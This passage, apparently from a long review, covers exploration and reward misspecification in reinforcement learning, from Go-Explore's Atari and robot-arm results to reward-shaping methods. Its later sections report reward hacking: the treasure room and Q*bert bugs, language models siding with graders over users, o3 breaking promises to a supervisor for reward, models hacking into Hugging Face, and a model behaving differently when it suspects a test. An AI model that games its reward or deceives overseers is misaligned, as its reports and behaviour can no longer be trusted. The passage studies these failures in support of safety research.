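| 2021 | Hand-built from room and position | 102,571 |
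| 2021, returning with a policy | Hand-built from room and position | 20,093 |

With better cells, Go-Explore's score rose from zero to 6,954, which amounts to about two treasures at 2,000 to 5,000 points each. When it shrank game images by a fixed amount, the search found most of its cells in the first 500 million frames and few after that, probably because it could not tell similar rooms apart.

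With hand-built cells, the best paths of the 2019 search averaged 70,264 points over 40 runs, but all five attempts to train a policy on a full-length path failed. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that the network, which sees only the screen, could not tell identical rooms apart. In one path, the agent crosses two rooms that each contain a pool, a vine, three rolling logs and a scorpion, moving left through one and right through the other.

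They therefore cut the stored paths to 9,000 actions, half a full game, and trained on the best of these, which averaged about 35,800 points. The ten resulting policies averaged 59,494 points. The best demonstration scored 45,643, so the policies had learned to collect treasures that the demonstrations missed. The highest score in a single game was 107,363.

The penalties caused trouble even at this stage. To save time, the backward algorithm ends any attempt whose score is lower than the demonstration's score 50 steps earlier. Suppose the demonstration loses a point at step 20. An agent that copies it perfectly also loses the point. At step 50, the algorithm compares the agent's score of −1 with the demonstration's score of 0 at step 0 and ends the attempt. To continue, the agent would have to avoid a penalty that the demonstration incurred. Ecoffet and colleagues fixed this by letting the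 agent fall up to 250 points behind.

The 2021 policies trained on whole games again and scored 102,571. Each learned from ten demonstrations plus an empty one, compared with four for the 2019 policies. The method also calculated the scale of the rewards automatically, added training directly on the demonstrated actions, and ran for 15 billion frames, up from about 12 billion. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear which mattered most.

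The policy-based version scored lower, but its task was harder. It faced sticky actions during exploration and could not restore saved states, so it had to return to every cell by playing the game. Its score was still rising when training ended after 10 billion frames. It also clipped the game's rewards to between −2 and 2, so a treasure counted only twice as much as a lost point. The effect of this clipping was limited because the agent earned separate rewards for following stored paths and, in the final tests, headed for the cell with the highest score in the archive.

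### The reward that Pitfall agents train on

An agent that stands still has failed at search if the goal is to maximize the game's score, but most Atari algorithms don't train on that score directly. They clip each reward to between −1 and 1 and discount future rewards, which can change which policy is best.

The shortened demonstrations collected about 35,800 points in 8,300 actions, or roughly one treasure every 800 actions. Suppose the agent is 800 actions from a treasure worth 3,500 points and cannot avoid losing one point after 100 actions. The table shows what the treasure and the lost point are each worth at the start of the trip.

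| Discount factor | Rewards | Treasure | Lost point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Clipped | 0.0003 | −0.37 |
| 0.99 | Unclipped | 1.1 | −0.37 |
| 0.999 | Clipped | 0.45 | −0.90 |
| 0.999 | Unclipped | 1,572 | −0.90 |

With clipped rewards, standing still is better than making the trip at either discount factor. Even a perfect optimiser would stand still, so this is a specification failure. Without clipping, making the trip is better, though at 0.99 losing four points at that stage would make standing still better. Fetching the treasure would be the best policy in all four cases for a player skilled enough to avoid every penalty, but an agent that is still learning would incur many penalties.

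Ecoffet and colleagues report that clipping rewards during robustification made learning on Pitfall nearly impossible, even though the agent started from points along paths that already led to treasure. The training reward was therefore still misleading after exploration had found the treasure. They scaled the rewards instead, and in 2021 they used a discount factor of 0.999. Part of Go-Explore's success on Pitfall therefore comes from a better training reward. Changing the reward alone is probably not enough, since Pop-Art, an earlier algorithm that avoids clipping by automatically rescaling its learning targets, scored −3 on Pitfall.

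### Montezuma's Revenge and nine other games

Ecoffet and colleagues ran the 2021 version with image cells on 11 games that researchers had considered hard to explore or that the best algorithms still played below human level. For each game, they made 50 exploration runs and trained five policies, each on demonstrations from ten different runs. The demonstrations came from the first 2 billion frames of exploration, and training a policy took 10 billion more, or 20 billion for Solaris. They tested the best saved network from each training run on 1,000 new episodes with sticky actions and random delays at the start.

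| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier algorithm | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 197,376 | 1,383 | 2,630 |
| Bowling | 260 | 69 | 160 |
| Centipede | 1,422,628 | 10,166 | 12,017 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −3,660 | −10,386 | −4,336 |
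| Solaris | 19,671 | 3,282 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 1,916 | 1,187 |

Montezuma's Revenge is mainly a test of sparse reward. Apart from the doors that tempt an agent to waste its keys, the points mostly lie along the right route. With hand-built cells, Go-Explore averaged 1,731,645 points, about 150 times the previous best and above the human record of 1.2 million. The policy-based version, also with hand-built cells, reached 97,728 after 12 billion frames.

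The largest of these scores are weaker evidence of exploration than they seem, because all levels after the third are nearly identical, and an agent that can finish the third can keep repeating what it did there. In the 2019 experiments, policies trained on demonstrations of three levels completed about 50 on average. The 2021 agents stopped mostly because the test ended after 400,000 frames. Without that limit, one of them frequently scored over 40 million, after the equivalent of 58 hours of play.

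In Skiing, an agent only loses points, so a run that has just begun always has a better score than one near the finish. If Go-Explore reported the best score in its archive, it could pick a path that had barely left the start. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore count only the scores of completed games. Clipping also hides the relative importance of different penalties in Skiing, so the final score of −3,660 is again due partly to the scaled rewards and partly to the search.

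Private Eye shows how much the second phase can improve scores. The paths from the exploration phase scored 60,529 on average, below the human average, but four of the five policies trained on them reliably reached the highest possible score.

The exploration phase alone found paths that beat the average human in all 55 Atari games that Ecoffet and colleagues tried. One was Seaquest, where an agent trained with evolution strategies had kept the submarine at the bottom until it ran out of air. Go-Explore's paths averaged 539,456 points there, against 64,985 for the best earlier algorithm. But these paths are fixed sequences of actions in a game without randomness, and Ecoffet and colleagues did not train policies for the 44 games outside the main set because of the cost. The earlier algorithm had also beaten the human average of 42,055, so Go-Explore was not the only algorithm that could escape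 the trap in Seaquest.

### A robot arm with one reward

The 2021 study also tested a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm earned a reward only when the object was on the target shelf. Roboticists often restrict an arm's movement so that it finds a grasp sooner, but all nine of this arm's joints could move freely.

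| Method | Runs | Frames per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20 | 1 billion | No reward found |
| PPO with a count-based bonus | 40 | 2 billion | No reward found |
| Go-Explore, exploration | 200 | 20 million | Every run found a successful path |
| Go-Explore, robustification | 200 | Under 2 billion for successful runs | 198 runs produced a reliable policy |

The bonus for entering a cell was 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes in which the arm had entered that cell. Go-Explore's exploration phase used the same hand-built cells, which describe the gripper, the object and the doors. But the bonus led the arm to only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore found.

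To find out why, Ecoffet and colleagues divided picking up the object into three steps: touching it with one side of the gripper, grasping it with both sides, and lifting it. They then compared how often 20 of the bonus runs had reached each step. In every run the arm touched and grasped the object, but in 18 of them it grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it. In one of the other two runs the arm never lifted the object, and in the last it lifted the object less than a tenth as often as it grasped it.

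A count ten times smaller makes the bonus about three times larger, so the arm stood to earn a larger bonus for grasping again. It had already grasped successfully but rarely managed to repeat it. Derailment would produce this pattern, because random movements would spoil a precise action, but so would a network that learned grasping slowly for some other reason. Running the bonus agent with less random movement would help to separate the two explanations.

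For robustification, Ecoffet and colleagues chose ten successful paths from a single exploration run, starting with the shortest and then adding the ones that differed most from those already chosen. In some paths the robot threw the object onto the shelf, and in others it put the object down gently. A training run counted as successful if the policy kept its success rate above 98.5% for more than 150 rounds of training. The reported 99% is the share of training runs that met this standard, and the two that failed had not met it after 3 billion frames.

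None of the methods received a shaped reward. Besides the reward for success, they received only a penalty of −1 for taking the object off the shelf again, which taught the arm to leave it there. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a dense reward would be hard to write because it would have to cover opening the door, reaching, grasping and carrying. Their argument is reasonable, but the experiment did not test a dense reward.

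Such a test would reward PPO for moving the gripper towards the object and the object towards the shelf. With a latched door in the way, the second reward could teach the arm to press the object against the door, much as the coffee robot stands against its wall. Running Go-Explore on the same reward would show whether its archive keeps it from getting stuck there. Without those two runs, the robot study is strong evidence that Go-Explore can handle a very sparse reward, but it doesn't show whether Go-Explore can handle a deceptive one.

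### How much of the difficulty was deception

Pitfall's rewards are both sparse and deceptive, so a good score doesn't show which problem Go-Explore solved. A direct test would remove the penalties and measure how much ordinary agents improve, as Malegaonkar and colleagues did with their invisible path. Neither Go-Explore paper includes this comparison.

The failed 2019 run gives some indirect evidence that Pitfall would be very hard even if nothing in it lost points. Go-Explore did not use the score to choose which cell to explore from, so penalties could not keep it near the start as they did other agents. It still reached only about 22 rooms and found no treasure. When Ecoffet and colleagues added the room number to the cells without changing the penalties, the search reached every room.

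Go-Explore was also partly vulnerable to deceptive rewards. The 2019 search with hand-built cells stopped at a local optimum of only about 63% of the maximum score. This is probably partly because a higher-scoring path replaces a lower-scoring one in the same cell, even if it took much longer.

A full game allows 18,000 actions. Suppose one path reaches a cell after 3,000 actions with 5,000 points, and another reaches it after 12,000 actions with 9,000 points. Go-Explore keeps the second because its score is higher. At one treasure every 800 actions, that path leaves time for about seven more treasures, while the discarded one left time for about 18. Choosing the higher current score therefore leads to a much lower final score, which is the same fault that traps the coffee robot. Including the elapsed time in each cell's definition would keep both paths but make the archive much larger.

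The humanoid in its three-sided enclosure and the invisible path with and without a penalty, both experiments from other teams, isolate deception better than anything in the Go-Explore papers. In both, the agent receives frequent misleading feedback, and the rest of the task is simple enough to show the effect. Go-Explore's design should suit these tasks because it chooses cells without using the reward, but the two Go-Explore papers don't test it on tasks of this kind.

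All of these tests also judge an agent by its score or by whether the object is on the shelf. They can therefore measure how well Go-Explore finds high-scoring behaviour, but they were not designed to test whether the score is the right thing to maximise.

### Resets, built-in knowledge and computing power

Critics object to the comparison with earlier algorithms on three main grounds. The first is that Go-Explore restores saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues defend this practice because engineers can do the same in modern simulators.

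The knowledge built into the hand-built cells may also explain part of Go-Explore's advantage. In the robot study, the bonus agent had the same knowledge and still failed, so knowledge alone does not explain the result there. The Atari experiments have no such control. A method by Evan Liu and others that also used knowledge of the game had scored about 15,000 on Pitfall, though without randomness in the test. This suggests that knowing the room and position helps a good deal by itself. The fairest comparison therefore uses the version with image cells, where Go-Explore's lead on Pitfall shrinks to about two treasures.

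The third factor is computing power. Go-Explore used 30 billion frames for each policy in the main Atari comparison, with 20 billion spread across ten exploration runs and 10 billion used for robustification. Agent57, a bonus-based method, used 100 billion. It was also tested under easier conditions, because only Go-Explore's tests included sticky actions. Go-Explore still scored higher in seven of the 11 games. Agent57 scored higher in the other four, including Pitfall, the most deceptive game in the set, where it scored 18,756 to Go-Explore's 6,954.

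The policy-based version avoids the first objection and partly answers the third. It used 10 to 12 billion frames. After 3.2 billion frames, it led DTSIL by about 6,000 points on Pitfall. DTSIL is a similar method that another team developed independently and tested without sticky actions. But because the policy-based version relied on hand-built cells, Ecoffet and colleagues say a fair comparison with Agent57 is not yet possible.

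### Scores in 2026

Researchers still use Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall to test exploration. *TopoExplore* (2026) uses Go-Explore's exploration phase, with its 2019 Atari settings, as a baseline on both games.

The best results without knowledge of the game now come from Go-With-Uncertainty, an algorithm that also restores saved states. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) report that it set record scores on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture by a wide margin. It doesn't need cells. It runs a group of copies of the game, each taking random actions for a few steps. Copies that die restart from the state of the current winner, the surviving copy with the most reward. Ties go to the copy in the least familiar state, as measured by the RND error. From time to time, every copy moves to the winner's state. The backward algorithm then trains a policy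 on the resulting paths, as in Go-Explore.

This search prioritizes reward, which looks risky in a deceptive game. If Pitfall's penalties count towards the total, a copy that has just lost a point ranks below one that has stayed still. The search's success would then be further evidence that scarce treasure is a greater obstacle in Pitfall than the penalties. Mhammedi and Cohan also used the method to train a simulated robot hand from images with only a sparse reward. They believe nobody had done this before without demonstrations.

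*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports the best results so far on ten of the hardest Atari games among agents that cannot restore states and learn from a single stream of play. The games include Pitfall and Skiing, and the largest gains came in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The paper's agent, Wayfarer, learns skills that each last for many steps, such as crossing a room. It rewards a skill for changing features of the screen that normally change slowly, because such changes often mean that the agent has got to a place that is hard to reach.

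Wayfarer also avoids clipping, so a treasure still counts for far more than a slip. It learns values on a compressed scale, where a return of 4,000 becomes about 62 and a return of −1 becomes about −0.4, and converts them back before choosing an action.

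## Whether better exploration leads to more reward hacking

Better exploration can fix a search failure, but if the reward is misspecified, it leads the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner. The designer may then be better off with an agent that explores badly.

Suppose the coffee robot earns 1 for each move towards the machine and a bonus of 1 for arriving, and has learned to walk round the wall and straight to the machine. Its last move, from (4,1), earns 2. If it explores more, it will eventually step back from (4,1) before returning and finishing, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52 at a discount factor of 0.9. Stepping back twice is worth 2.94, and pacing back and forth forever is worth 4.74. With more exploration, the robot therefore learns to pace forever instead of fetching coffee.

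Whether this happens in practice depends on where the search goes as well as how far.

### The treasure room curse

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. The game normally moves the player to the next level after some time, but a particular sequence of actions prevents this and lets the player collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues report that Go-Explore discovered this little-known bug, the "treasure room curse", in the 2019 experiments.

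Ecoffet and colleagues made 100 exploration runs with image cells, of which 57 solved the first level. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring path exploited the bug. The other 43 runs never finished the level, so they presumably had no chance to exploit it. Before choosing demonstrations for the second phase, the researchers filtered out the paths that triggered the bug. This filter works only for an exploit that someone has recognised. It also leaves the reward unchanged, so a policy that came across the bug during later training would still have been rewarded for using it.

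Runs with hand-built cells reached an average of 238 rooms, against 35 with image cells, yet they spent less time on the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that the hand-built cells recorded the level number and the search preferred cells on the highest level reached so far, so it moved on to new levels instead of returning to an old treasure room. Image cells did not give the search the level number.

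The selection rule for image cells probably made the problem worse. When Go-Explore finds a better path to a cell, it resets the count of times it has chosen that cell. With the settings used for image cells in Montezuma's Revenge, the reset raises a familiar cell's selection weight from about 1.1 to about 4.2 until the cell is next chosen. Each new gem raised the score, so each one could make the search more likely to return to the treasure room. The rule for hand-built cells did not use that count.

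The hand-built runs also scored higher, averaging 148,220 points against 57,439 for the image-cell runs, and their best scores came from paths through many levels. The exploit in the image-cell runs therefore seems to have been a local optimum that a better search escaped. With unlimited time, the exploit might still score higher, because the gems never run out. The comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration, though, because the hand-built runs also used the level number, which reflected what the designers counted as progress.

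### A bug in Q*bert

An agent can find an exploit without any special exploration method. *Back to Basics* (2018) tested a simple evolution strategy on Atari games, with no novelty score or exploration bonus, and the strategy found a bug in Q*bert. After one hour of training, the best of its three listed scores was 8,000. After five hours, the three scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137.

The exploit was unreliable. In 22 of 30 test games, the same network got a low score because the starting conditions were slightly different. If it scored nearly a million points in each of the other eight games, that would explain both the average of 263,242 and the spread of 433,050.

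The algorithm and the reward were the same after five hours as after one, so the extra training is the most likely cause. But an agent that trains for longer also tries more things and becomes more skilled, and either could have led it to the bug.

### More capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested the effect of capability more directly by training agents on nine faulty proxy rewards across four environments and scoring the agents on the true reward. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

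The study sorts the faults into three types and illustrates them with traffic control, where the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which affects carbon emissions. A *misweighted* proxy includes both but gets their relative importance wrong. A proxy with an *ontological* fault uses the wrong quantity to measure the right concept, such as average speed in place of commute time. A proxy with a fault of *scope* measures the right thing over too small an area, such as a single stretch of road.

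In some cases the study found a *phase transition*, a sudden change in behaviour as the agent's capacity increased. The coffee grid has a similar jump. With the reward for progress and a goal bonus of 1, a robot with a discount factor of 0.78 should enter the machine, because pacing is worth only 1.99. At 0.79, pacing is worth 2.10, so a slightly more far-sighted robot should stop fetching coffee altogether. An engineer who tested only robots below the threshold would see no sign of this change.

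Greater capability can increase reward hacking even when exploration stays the same. A small network may find an exploit by chance but be unable to repeat it, while a larger one learns to carry it out every time.

### Language models that follow the grader

Engineers now train language models with a lot of reinforcement learning, often using an automated *grader* that scores each answer, for example by running tests on code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether this training makes models *reward-seeking*, meaning that they base their behaviour on what they believe the grader rewards.

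Ordinary tests cannot settle this. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that does as intended. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents about a world in which, for instance, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

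Δ = logit R(grader prefers them, users do not) − logit R(users prefer them, grader does not)

where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe the two parties as having conflicting preferences. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed that other parties shared it, so a change in behaviour did not show whom the model was trying to please. Højmark and colleagues tested the final method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

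They then applied it to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during the run, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

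In one test, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a task. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards completing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second at the early stage, and about 68 times as high at the late stage. The late model could be very honest, but only if it believed honesty earned reward.

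These stages differ in how much reinforcement learning the model had received, and probably also in how skilled it was and how many kinds of strategies it had tried. The study is good evidence that something about longer training increased reward-seeking in this run, but it does not test the effect of exploration separately. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments that are easy to hack differently from those that are hard to hack, and that this difference grows during training.

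The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to show which difference was responsible.

### Seeking reward without hacking it

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the boat that circled a lagoon for points to distinguish reward hacking from reward seeking. The boat hacked its reward but did not seek it, because it had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, as when it considers writing code to fool its tests, reasons that a grader would probably notice, and solves the task properly.

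The number of reward hacks can therefore fall while reward-seeking rises, as long as the grader is good. Meinke expects reward-seeking models to misbehave once they predict that the grader is absent or easy to fool, and cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded that action, and that the models found it by pursuing a high score. If so, limiting what a model explores in training would not prevent every hack, since a reward-seeker can work out new ones later.

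Training a model to hack can also strengthen its reward-seeking. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to reward hack shifted by an average of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. An exploit that a model finds through exploration could have a similar effect if training keeps rewarding it, although the models in this experiment were deliberately trained on hacks.

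### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Engineers can also broaden training by adding more kinds of task. This differs from exploration within a task, but it changes which strategies succeed. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

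A simpler model, in the blog post *Physics of RL*, helps to explain why. In each environment, a model seeks reward with probability p and earns s on average when it does. Otherwise it relies on skills specific to that environment and earns l. Its expected reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

Suppose p starts at 0.001, s is 0.8 and l is 0.5. If training follows the slope of expected reward, with p and l expressed as log-odds, the initial slope for reward-seeking is p(1 − p)(s − l), or about 0.0003. The initial slope for the local skill is (1 − p) × l(1 − l), or about 0.25. In a single environment, l therefore reaches s long before reward-seeking becomes common.

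With 1,000 such environments, each local skill still gets a push of 0.25 from its own environment. But if reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments, the 1,000 small pushes towards it add up to 0.3, so it can spread before the local skills have closed the gap. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes.

The result depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as the local skills. The post acknowledges other unrealistic assumptions, such as treating every attempt as either reward-seeking or not. A commenter objected that arithmetic transfers widely without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training should also favour useful skills that transfer widely, so its overall effect on hacking is hard to predict.

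### Separating exploration from training time

Two studies from November 2026 borrow equations from evolutionary biology that help to separate these causes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour will become from how common it was before reinforcement learning and how much it helps the model earn reward. In the simplest version of this approach, if a behaviour has a constant reward advantage a, its share p of the model's attempts follows

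log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + cat

where p₀ is the starting share, c is the learning speed and t is the amount of training. Exploration can raise p₀, training time raises t, and the reward largely determines a.

Suppose a hack initially appears in one of every 1,000 attempts. For it to appear in half of all attempts, the product cat has to reach 6.9. If wider exploration makes the hack ten times as common at the start, cat has to reach only 4.6, which takes a third less training. Doubling the hack's reward advantage would halve the training needed. If the advantage is zero or negative, the hack does not spread, however often the model tries it.

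Exploration matters most for very rare hacks. A model that makes 100,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of producing a hack that occurs once in a million attempts. If exploration makes the hack ten times as common, the chance rises to 63%. Once the hack occurs, training can reinforce it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* tested a related equation in which reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores among a model's answers to the same prompt. With one constant fitted on a single run, the equation predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. More varied answers should therefore speed up learning whether the reward is right or wrong. The team used the equation's predictions to design filters and reward changes that reduced unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting.

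A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait to how closely the trait is associated with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If answers that earn high reward happen to share another trait, that trait becomes more common too. Their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in language models. An unwanted trait therefore doesn't always mean that the model has found an exploit.

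The direction of early exploration may matter as well as its breadth. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes a self-reinforcing process in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine which solution it learns. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues on theoretical grounds that engineers should steer exploration, because the reward can only act on behaviour the model tries. The preference for higher levels in Montezuma's Revenge is a small example of such steering.

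A direct test would keep the model, the reward and the amount of training fixed, vary only how widely the model explores, and count the hacks. Exploration could be varied by changing the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a language model's choices are. Best-of-n sampling comes close to this test because it changes only the number of answers drawn from a fixed model. Gao and colleagues found that true quality rose and then fell as n increased, which suggests that more search eventually finds the reward's mistakes. However, best-of-n selects finished answers and does not train the model on them.

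### Using exploration to test a reward

An agent that finds an exploit in a simulator does no harm, and the engineer can repair the reward before using the system. A strong explorer can roughly substitute for a perfect optimiser, but the reward may still be faulty even if the explorer finds no exploit.

Repeating the search makes missing a bug less likely. The treasure room bug produced the best path in 51 of 100 Go-Explore runs, so one run would have a 49% chance of ending without it, but five runs would all end without it only about 3% of the time. The final policy also needs several tests. At the rate in *Back to Basics*, the Q*bert bug would be absent from one game 73% of the time, and from all ten of ten games about 4% of the time.

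Ecoffet and colleagues point out that this kind of search is commercially valuable for finding bugs in games and simulators before release. They also propose using Go-Explore to deliberately search a simulator for many different catastrophes, rather than finding them only when a faulty reward leads there. Engineers could then use these catastrophes to train agents to act more carefully in the real world.

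These tests need a simulator that reproduces the relevant flaws and a person or program that can recognise bad behaviour. They are also less reliable when the model knows it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader's judgments can earn full marks in every added test, so training has nothing to correct. In one example they selected, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the users' preferences as a test and submitted the code the users preferred.

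## Reward designs that try to keep the task goal, compared

A search for exploits can expose a faulty reward, but the designer then has to find a better one. The safest candidate is often the sparse reward they were trying to improve on.

In the coffee robot example with a discount factor of 0.5, the distance penalty made waiting at the wall the best policy. The designer could replace that penalty with −1 for every move that does not end at the machine. Waiting forever would then be worth −2, and the six-move detour would be worth −(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625), or about −1.94. The detour is better at any discount factor between 0 and 1, because the penalties stop when the robot arrives. This removes the specification failure, but a robot that has never reached the machine receives −1 whatever it does, so it cannot learn from the reward which moves are better.

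### Treating a failure as success at another goal

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) kept the sparse reward and changed what the agent learns from its failures. Their policy network takes the goal as an extra input. After each episode, the algorithm stores every step twice, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and once with a goal it actually reached, such as the final state. It recalculates the reward for the second copy. If the coffee robot ends at (2,0), the second copy treats (2,0) as the goal, so the failed trip becomes a successful example of going there.

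This works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. It requires an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen.

In a toy problem, the agent sees a row of n bits and a target pattern. It flips one bit per move and receives a reward of −1 each time until the two match. DQN alone solved this only up to 13 bits. With hindsight replay, it solved up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that better exploration methods would not help, because no agent could visit more than a tiny fraction of so many states.

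They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward was −1 until the object was close enough to the target. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous movement, failed at all three tasks. Adding a count-based bonus produced some progress on sliding and none on the others. With hindsight replay, the arm learned all three almost perfectly.

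The team also replaced the sparse reward with several shaped ones of the form

λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

where s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the action, g is the target, λ is 0 or 1, and p is 1 or 2. With λ = 0 the arm incurs a penalty for distance, and with λ = 1 it earns a reward for progress. The arm did not learn any of the tasks with any of these rewards, whether or not it used hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and adding a term to draw the gripper towards the object did not help either.

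In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, possibly because an arm that cannot yet aim loses reward on average by pushing, wherever the target is. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance to the target, the box is 20 cm away, and a push moves it 5 cm in a random direction. The penalty rises from 400 to an average of 425, because movements towards and away from the target cancel out and the push itself adds 5². Under the sparse reward, a bad push does not increase the penalty.

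An arm that avoids the box has failed at search, since moving the box to the target would earn more even under the shaped reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues also suspect that the shaped reward is misspecified, because it depends on distance at every step while success depends only on where the object ends up. But their shaped rewards replaced the success reward instead of adding to it, so the experiment does not show how well potential-based shaping would have worked.

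Hindsight replay needs a way to tell which goal each state achieves, which is easy for the position of a box and harder for "a tidy kitchen". It worked best when the substitute goals were states that the agent reached later in the same episode, with four or eight substitutes per step. Only these goals solved the sliding task almost perfectly. With more than eight substitutes, performance fell because too little of the stored data still had the original goal. For the lifting task, the team started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, but later found this unnecessary if they sometimes placed the target on the table.

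The method does not choose where to explore. If every failed trip ends on the near side of the wall, the coffee robot becomes very good at reaching places on that side.

### Pushing paired attempts apart

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, wanted to keep the guidance that distance gives without the traps. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs the same policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. It then scores each attempt partly by how far it ended from the other. If an attempt ends at s, the goal is g and the other attempt ended at s̄, the reward is 1 if s is within a set tolerance of the goal, and otherwise

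min(0, d(s, s̄) − d(s, g))

where d is distance. To apply this to the coffee grid, suppose the robot receives a reward only for its final cell and the other attempt got stuck at the wall.

| Final cell | Distance reward alone | Reward when the other attempt ended at (2,0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | −3 | −2 |
| (2,0), at the wall | −2 | −2 |
| (2,1) | −3 | −2 |
| (2,2) | −4 | −2 |
| (3,2) | −3 | 0 |
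| (4,2) | −2 | 0 |
| (4,1) | −1 | 0 |
| (4,0), the machine | 1 | 1 |

Every cell on the near side of the wall now scores −2, so the robot no longer loses reward by leaving (2,0), though it still has to get over the top by chance. Without the cap at zero, (4,2) would score 2, and the robot would do better by stopping there than by reaching the machine.

The method also leaves the closer attempt out of training unless it reached the goal or the two attempts ended within a threshold ε of each other. The closer attempt is usually the one in the trap, and training on it would draw the policy further in. Once one attempt reaches the goal, s̄ and g are almost the same place, so the two distances cancel and the other attempt earns the sparse reward again, 1 for success and about 0 for failure.

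Trott and colleagues compared several designs on a maze with many dead ends, running each design five times. PPO with the plain distance reward never reached the goal and always settled in a corridor at the top. Hindsight replay succeeded in one run, a curiosity bonus rarely succeeded, and RND never did. Sibling Rivalry succeeded in all five runs. In a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the distance reward failed again, and the curiosity bonus found the goal in two of five runs. Hindsight replay found it in three but never performed well, while Sibling Rivalry again succeeded in every run.

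A distance reward can fail even when the agent never has to move away from its goal. In a third task, the agent moved around a blank 13-by-13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. With the distance reward, PPO learned to stop switching pixels. If the picture has ten lit pixels, a random switch on a blank grid is wrong 94% of the time, so the agent learns to avoid switching before it learns where switching is right. Sibling Rivalry prevented this, but hindsight replay also learned the task quickly.

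This result seems to conflict with Andrychowicz and colleagues' report that a distance reward works on the bit-flipping problem. The starting point may explain the difference. In the bit-flipping problem, the starting pattern and the target were both random, so about half of all first flips were correct and an untrained agent had no reason to avoid flipping. The learning algorithms also differed. When Trott and colleagues tried DQN on the pixel task with more frequent rewards, it gradually learned.

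Sibling Rivalry needs two full attempts for every start and goal, and it often discards one of them. The engineer also has to tune ε, with lower values favouring exploration over following the distance. In the longest U-shaped mazes, where nearly every point scored worse than the trap, success depended heavily on the value chosen.

### Shaping that changes during training

An engineer can revise a reward as the agent learns instead of choosing it once. Bahrpeyma sorts such methods by how they treat the task reward. Some add a changing signal to it, some replace it, some redistribute or relabel it, as hindsight replay does, and some leave it alone and change another part of training. The theorem on potential-based shaping applies directly only to methods that add a signal in the required form.

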